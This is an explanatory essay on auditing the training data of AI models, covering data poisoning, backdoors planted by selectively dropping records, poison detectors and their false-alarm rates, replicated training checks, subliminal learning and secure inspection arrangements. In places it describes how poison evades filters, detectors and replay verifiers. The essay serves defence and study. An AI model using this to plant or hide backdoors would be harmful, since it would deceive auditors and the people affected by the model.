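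Most text on the web is unsigned. A company that collects web pages could sign what it downloads, but its signature would show only that it found a page in a certain form, not who wrote the page or whether it contains poison. If the auditor accepted signatures only from a short list of trusted publishers, the provider could not train on most of the web. If anyone could register a key, an attacker could too, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor in their experiments.

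A provider can also mislead the auditor without using a single false record. Suppose clinics have signed six genuine records, again with the number of conditions first and the cost in thousands of dollars second:

| Records used | Σx² | Σxy | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six: (1,1), (1,3), (2,2), (2,6), (3,3), (3,9) | 28 | 56 | 2 |
| The cheaper patients: (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| The more expensive patients: (1,3), (2,6), (3,9) | 14 | 42 | 3 |

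An insurer that wants to justify higher premiums can train its model on only the three expensive patients. The model then predicts $3,000 per condition instead of $2,000. All the signatures are valid, and a test of how many conditions the patients have finds nothing unusual, because each number of conditions accounts for a third of the patients in both datasets.

Selection might even create a backdoor. Suppose 40 genuine claims contain the same odd pair of billing codes, and independent doctors approved 20 and denied 20. If the insurer drops the 20 approvals, the model may learn to deny any claim with these codes. The dataset would contain no false records or labels, so an investigator who compared every record with the clinics' files would find no discrepancy and would have to look for claims missing from the dataset.

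To prevent this, the auditor could make the insurer use every record that fits a rule they agreed on beforehand. Each clinic would sign the number of records it has for the year and the root of a tree containing them all, and the insurer would prove that it left out only the records the rule excludes. If the full set is too large for training, a sample could be drawn using verified randomness. The insurer could no longer pick records for their effect on the model, but a clinic could still leave some out of its tree. People who cannot afford to see a doctor would have no records in any clinic's tree, so a model trained on complete and genuine data could still underestimate what their care would cost.

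## What can an inspector find with access to the dataset?

An inspector with access to the insurer's records can call a clinic about a named patient, follow up anything odd and notice faults that nobody thought to write a test for. No proof about hidden data allows this. But without a commitment to the training data, the inspector has to trust the insurer that these are the records the model was trained on, and an insurer with a poisoned dataset could show them a clean copy instead.

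With a commitment, the inspector can hash the records on their own computer and compare the resulting Merkle root with the published one. If the roots match, the records are the committed ones, and the proof of training shows that the insurer trained on them.

The inspector can do this with a random sample of the dataset. Every record has a fixed position in the tree, so the inspector can draw positions at random and ask the insurer to open them. In a tree of 260 million records, each answer consists of the record, the random value from its hash and 28 other hashes. ZKAudit's separate commitments allow the same spot checks without a tree. Either way, the insurer cannot choose which records are checked or replace a faulty record with a clean one. It could still claim to have lost a record, so the inspector should count every record that the insurer fails to open as faulty.

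### What a random sample reveals

If a share p of the records is faulty, a random sample of n records contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the insurer entered the wrong cost for 5% of its patients. If the inspector compares 100 random records with the clinics' files, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A missing group is also easy to notice. If a tenth of the insurer's customers live in rural counties, a random sample of 100 from a representative dataset should contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.003%.

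A sample without faults also gives an upper limit on the faulty share. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so the inspector can be 95% confident that the share is below 3/n. After 300 clean records the limit is 1%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%.

For an insurer's cost data, 0.03% is a strict limit. For a language model's training text, it leaves plenty of room for a backdoor. The largest models of Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if a document averages 1,000 tokens. Of these, 0.03% is 78,000 documents, and 250 were enough. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one of the 250 is

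1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, the inspector would have to read about 3.1 million documents. At one minute each, this would take one person about 26 years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only half, they would have to read about 6.2 million documents.

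The odds improve a lot if the inspector knows where to look. If all 250 documents came from one website that supplied 100,000 documents, reading 1,200 documents from that site would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Signed records give the inspector source labels that the provider could not invent, so the inspector can sample heavily from sites where anyone can post and lightly from a publisher's archive.

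### Detectors that read everything

Software can read every record. To test a poison detector, researchers plant poison in a known dataset and measure how much of the poison the detector flags and how much clean data it flags by mistake.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how each training example would change the model. It computes the example's gradient in the model's last layer and scores how evenly the gradient spreads over different directions. The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. With four directions, strengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.12, while four strengths of 25 give 1. The researchers reason that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, whereas a poisoned one has to train it on both the normal task and the trigger, so its gradient is more spread out.

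GradSentry was tested on Llama 2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four sets of questions and answers with 10% of the examples poisoned. It found every poisoned example for all four types of trigger, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering. But its reported scores imply that on WebQA, one of the four sets, it also flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. An older detector, GraCeFul, raised no false alarms there but missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples. A third, CUBE, found them all but also flagged at least a fifth of the clean examples. The planted answers in these tests all told the reader to click on a malicious link, which is a much more obvious fault than a wrongly denied claim.

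A detector's results can differ widely between tests. *ProtegoFed* (2026) studies instruction tuning by several organisations that keep their data separate. Its own detector found nearly all the poison, including 99.08% in one of the hardest cases, but another detector, CUBE, found none in some settings. So an inspector can't assume that a published detection rate applies to a different dataset.

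Filters that flag unnatural text do worse. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports on a filter that flags text with high perplexity. At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and none in two other datasets. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more. The filter failed because the poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones. A second filter, which flags examples that the model predicts badly, failed in the same way.

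Many developers filter web text for quality before pretraining, which removes some crude poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked all the poisoned texts as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested more natural text by replacing real comments on saved web pages with planted ones. After rule-based, language and quality filters, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments remained, compared with 7.2% of those with the original comments, so the filters removed the poisoned pages only slightly more often. A provider's assurance that it used standard quality filters is therefore weak evidence that its data are free of poison.

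An AI agent can also inspect a dataset more as a person would, by forming a suspicion and testing it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an agent eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, together with their training data. The harmful datasets had passed ordinary content filters. The agent could read records, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run code. In the most successful audits, it worked out a trigger or a cipher from the training data, then tried it on the model.

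With all its tools, the agent caught the harmful models in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 23.1% with only the data and 1.4% with only the models. An inspector should therefore ask to question the model as well as read the dataset. An agent that reviewed the results of ten audits, each using only the data and the models, caught 49.4% without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

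Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Much stronger models have appeared since, and repeating the test with one of them would probably find more.

| Detector | What it examined | Poison caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry, tested by Zhao and colleagues | WebQA, 10% poisoned | 100% | 8–10% |
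| GraCeFul, same test | WebQA, 10% poisoned | 89–90% | About 0% |
| CUBE, same test | WebQA, 10% poisoned | 100% | 20–23% |
| Perplexity filter, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | MMLU | 2.8% | At most 5% |
| Agent with all tools, Egler and colleagues | 13 fine-tuned models and their data | 56.2% | 1% |
| Agent with the data only, same test | 13 fine-tuning datasets | 23.1% | 1% |

The first four rows count individual examples, and the last two count whole audits. The false-alarm rates for the first three detectors follow from their reported scores and the 10% poisoning rate.

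If poison is very rare, even a detector that catches all of it will flag mostly clean documents. Suppose GradSentry performed as well on 260 million documents as it did on WebQA, where it flagged 9% of clean documents. It would flag all 250 poisoned documents along with about 23 million clean ones. A random sample of 10,000 flagged documents would then have a 10% chance of containing poison, up from 1% without the detector. A provider could delete everything flagged and accept the loss of clean text, but an inspector who has to show that a provider planted poison needs to find an example.

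### Training the model again

An inspector with the data and the training code can also ask someone else to repeat the training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check cloud companies. A client sends its data and instructions to one company, which trains the model and returns the weights every few thousand steps. The client asks other companies to repeat some of these stretches of training from the same starting weights.

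Honest servers return slightly different weights because of random choices and rounding, but their models behave almost identically. A server that adds a backdoor has to teach the model something extra, which changes its behaviour. The client measures the distance between each pair of models, meaning how differently they behave. With eight honest servers and eight dishonest ones, there are 120 pairs, of which 28 are between two honest servers. These 28 distances form a tight cluster. A statistical test checks whether a server's distances to the others fit this cluster.

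Jia and colleagues repeated the test 15 times, mostly with image classifiers, and it was correct for 239 of the 240 servers. It was also correct for all five servers in a small experiment with a text classifier. The method assumes that dishonest servers neither collude nor plant the same backdoor, and its main statistical test needs about six honest servers. The measure of behaviour works only for classifiers, so the method does not yet cover models that write text.

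The client also has to check the stretches that were tampered with. If a run has 45 stretches and the client repeats nine, a server that tampers with only one has an 80% chance of escaping the check. Repeating the nine stretches on each of two extra servers adds 40% to the training work.

The paper on *OVIG*, the replay scheme based on gradients, later reported weaknesses in this approach. It introduced an attack that changes selected predictions while trying to stay within a verifier's tolerance. The attack got past Jia and colleagues' method and two other replay checks in at least one setting each, but it failed against *OVIG* in every test. *OVIG* compares the gradients themselves and sets its tolerance from honest runs on different GPUs. In tests with fixed training settings, it wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. However, it needs a committee with an honest majority and does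 not keep the data private during a dispute.

Repeating the training run adds little for an auditor who already has a full proof of training, because the proof rules out the same deviations. Neither method detects poisoned data. If a client's dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, every honest server trains on them and returns the same backdoored model. A server that returns a different model might have secretly removed the poisoned documents.

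### Data that look harmless one by one

So far, the inspector has been looking for bad records. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a language model picks up a trait from data that have nothing visibly to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment as follows:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
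2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, even though a person who read all its training data would find only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects with computer code and written-out reasoning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) recounts that their attempts to pass a trait between different models mostly failed. The student and the teacher usually had to share a base model.

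A toy example shows one possible reason. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for the input (x₁, x₂). The base model's weights are (1, 1) and the teacher's are (1, 2). The teacher's trait is its higher output for the input (0, 1), which is 2 instead of 1. The student starts as a copy of the base model and trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one training step adds 0.5·(3 − 2) = 0.5 to each of the student's weights. The weights become (1.5, 1.5), so the student's output for (0, 1) rises to 1.5, halfway to the teacher's. A student that started with weights (3, 0) would already output 3 for the training input, so training would not change its weights.

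Language models are far more complicated, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism and how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they trained only LoRA's added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was strongest with a medium number of added weights. The wording around the question also mattered. When a Qwen model had the same standard introduction in training and testing, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With no introduction in testing, it was about 13%.

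*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic result, but the effect was stronger in Qwen than in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Preferences for politicians generally passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also became more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, so an inspector who tests for only one preference could miss part of the change.

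Ordinary text may pass traits between models better than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which it passed a trait between models with different architectures. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filters caught every example of a standard planted trigger, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, but caught less than 6% of covertly biased text. The biased text also influenced models from other families.

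Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a chatbot on letters written by an older chatbot that is biased against patients from one region. The letters never mention the region. An inspector could read and approve every letter, and the new chatbot might still pick up the bias, an effect called subliminal learning. The sampling formula would not help, because it assumes that an inspector can recognize a faulty record. Egler and colleagues' agent had its lowest detection rate on subliminal learning, even with access to both models.

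The inspector should therefore also ask who or what wrote the data. If it was a model, the inspector can examine that model and the instructions it received. The insurer could commit to the older chatbot and use proofs of inference to show that it wrote the letters. The inspector can also question the new chatbot about patients from different regions, though this only reveals biases that the inspector thinks to test for.

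### Ways to give access

Insurers will not publish their patients' records so that inspectors can read them. There are four main ways to give access without publication:

| Arrangement | Who or what examines the records | What the insurer and the regulator have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | An outside expert | The expert's honesty, skill and security |
| Secure room | An inspector who cannot take the data away | The room's equipment and the checks on what leaves it |
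| Trusted hardware | A program inside a protected area of a chip | The chip's maker and its protection against physical attack |
| Joint computation | A program running on data split into secret shares | That the parties holding the shares do not pool them |

A third-party inspector can read records, call clinics and change plans if they find something odd. But the inspector would see the company's trade secrets. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also object that such audits are expensive and that the two sides often have nobody they both trust. For example, a photographer who wants to know whether a company used their pictures would first have to persuade the company to admit an inspector.

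In a secure room, an inspector can still read the dataset but can take less away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes something similar for checking how countries or companies use AI chips. Its design does not require chips that both sides trust. Devices record network traffic and commit to the records, and the parties later evaluate a random sample on machines with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback, in case they mature enough to become the better choice.

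An insurer's regulator could bring its own software into such a room and leave with only an agreed report. But an inspector can remember a patient's name, and a dishonest one could hide information in the report's wording. The insurer will want a short report in a fixed format, while the regulator will want enough space to describe an unexpected fault.

With trusted hardware, no person has to see the records. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which the provider loads its model and the auditor loads its tests into a protected area, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public registry. Neither party sees what the other loaded. A prototype on Amazon's cloud cost 2.2 times as much as running the same tests on an ordinary processor. An inspector could run a poison detector or an AI agent on the committed data in the same way, after the protected area has checked the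 data against the Merkle root. However, a program that can only return an agreed answer cannot investigate outside the dataset, for example by calling a clinic about a suspicious bill.

Joint computation on encrypted or secret-shared data has the same limitation and uses far more resources. Simple checks, such as Duddu and colleagues' count of a group's members, need little traffic, but running a language model over every record would need far more. Joint computation is attractive if the two sides can't agree on an expert, room or chip, but they still have to agree in advance on what to compute.

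Practitioners compared several of these options at the AViD workshop, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held on 17 May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that confidential computing, the industry's name for trusted hardware, is already available in modern processors and some AI chips. But users have to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys, and protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited. Current versions are also generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

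The workshop's participants paid particular attention to proving which model is running, which they considered solvable with current methods and commercially useful. They saw proofs about training, such as proofs of how much computation a developer used, as a direction for future research. Another open question was how AI models could analyse confidential material and release only aggregated results. Such analysis would suit dataset inspection because an AI agent can read more than a person and the operators can erase its memory afterwards.

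*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that useful assurance will probably combine methods that rest on different kinds of trust and fail in different ways. An insurer and its regulator could run detectors over the whole dataset in trusted hardware and let a person read the flagged records, plus a random sample, in a secure room. The random sample matters because a provider that knows the detectors can write poison they miss. The records given to the detectors and to the reader should be checked against the same published root, or the insurer could give each a different dataset.
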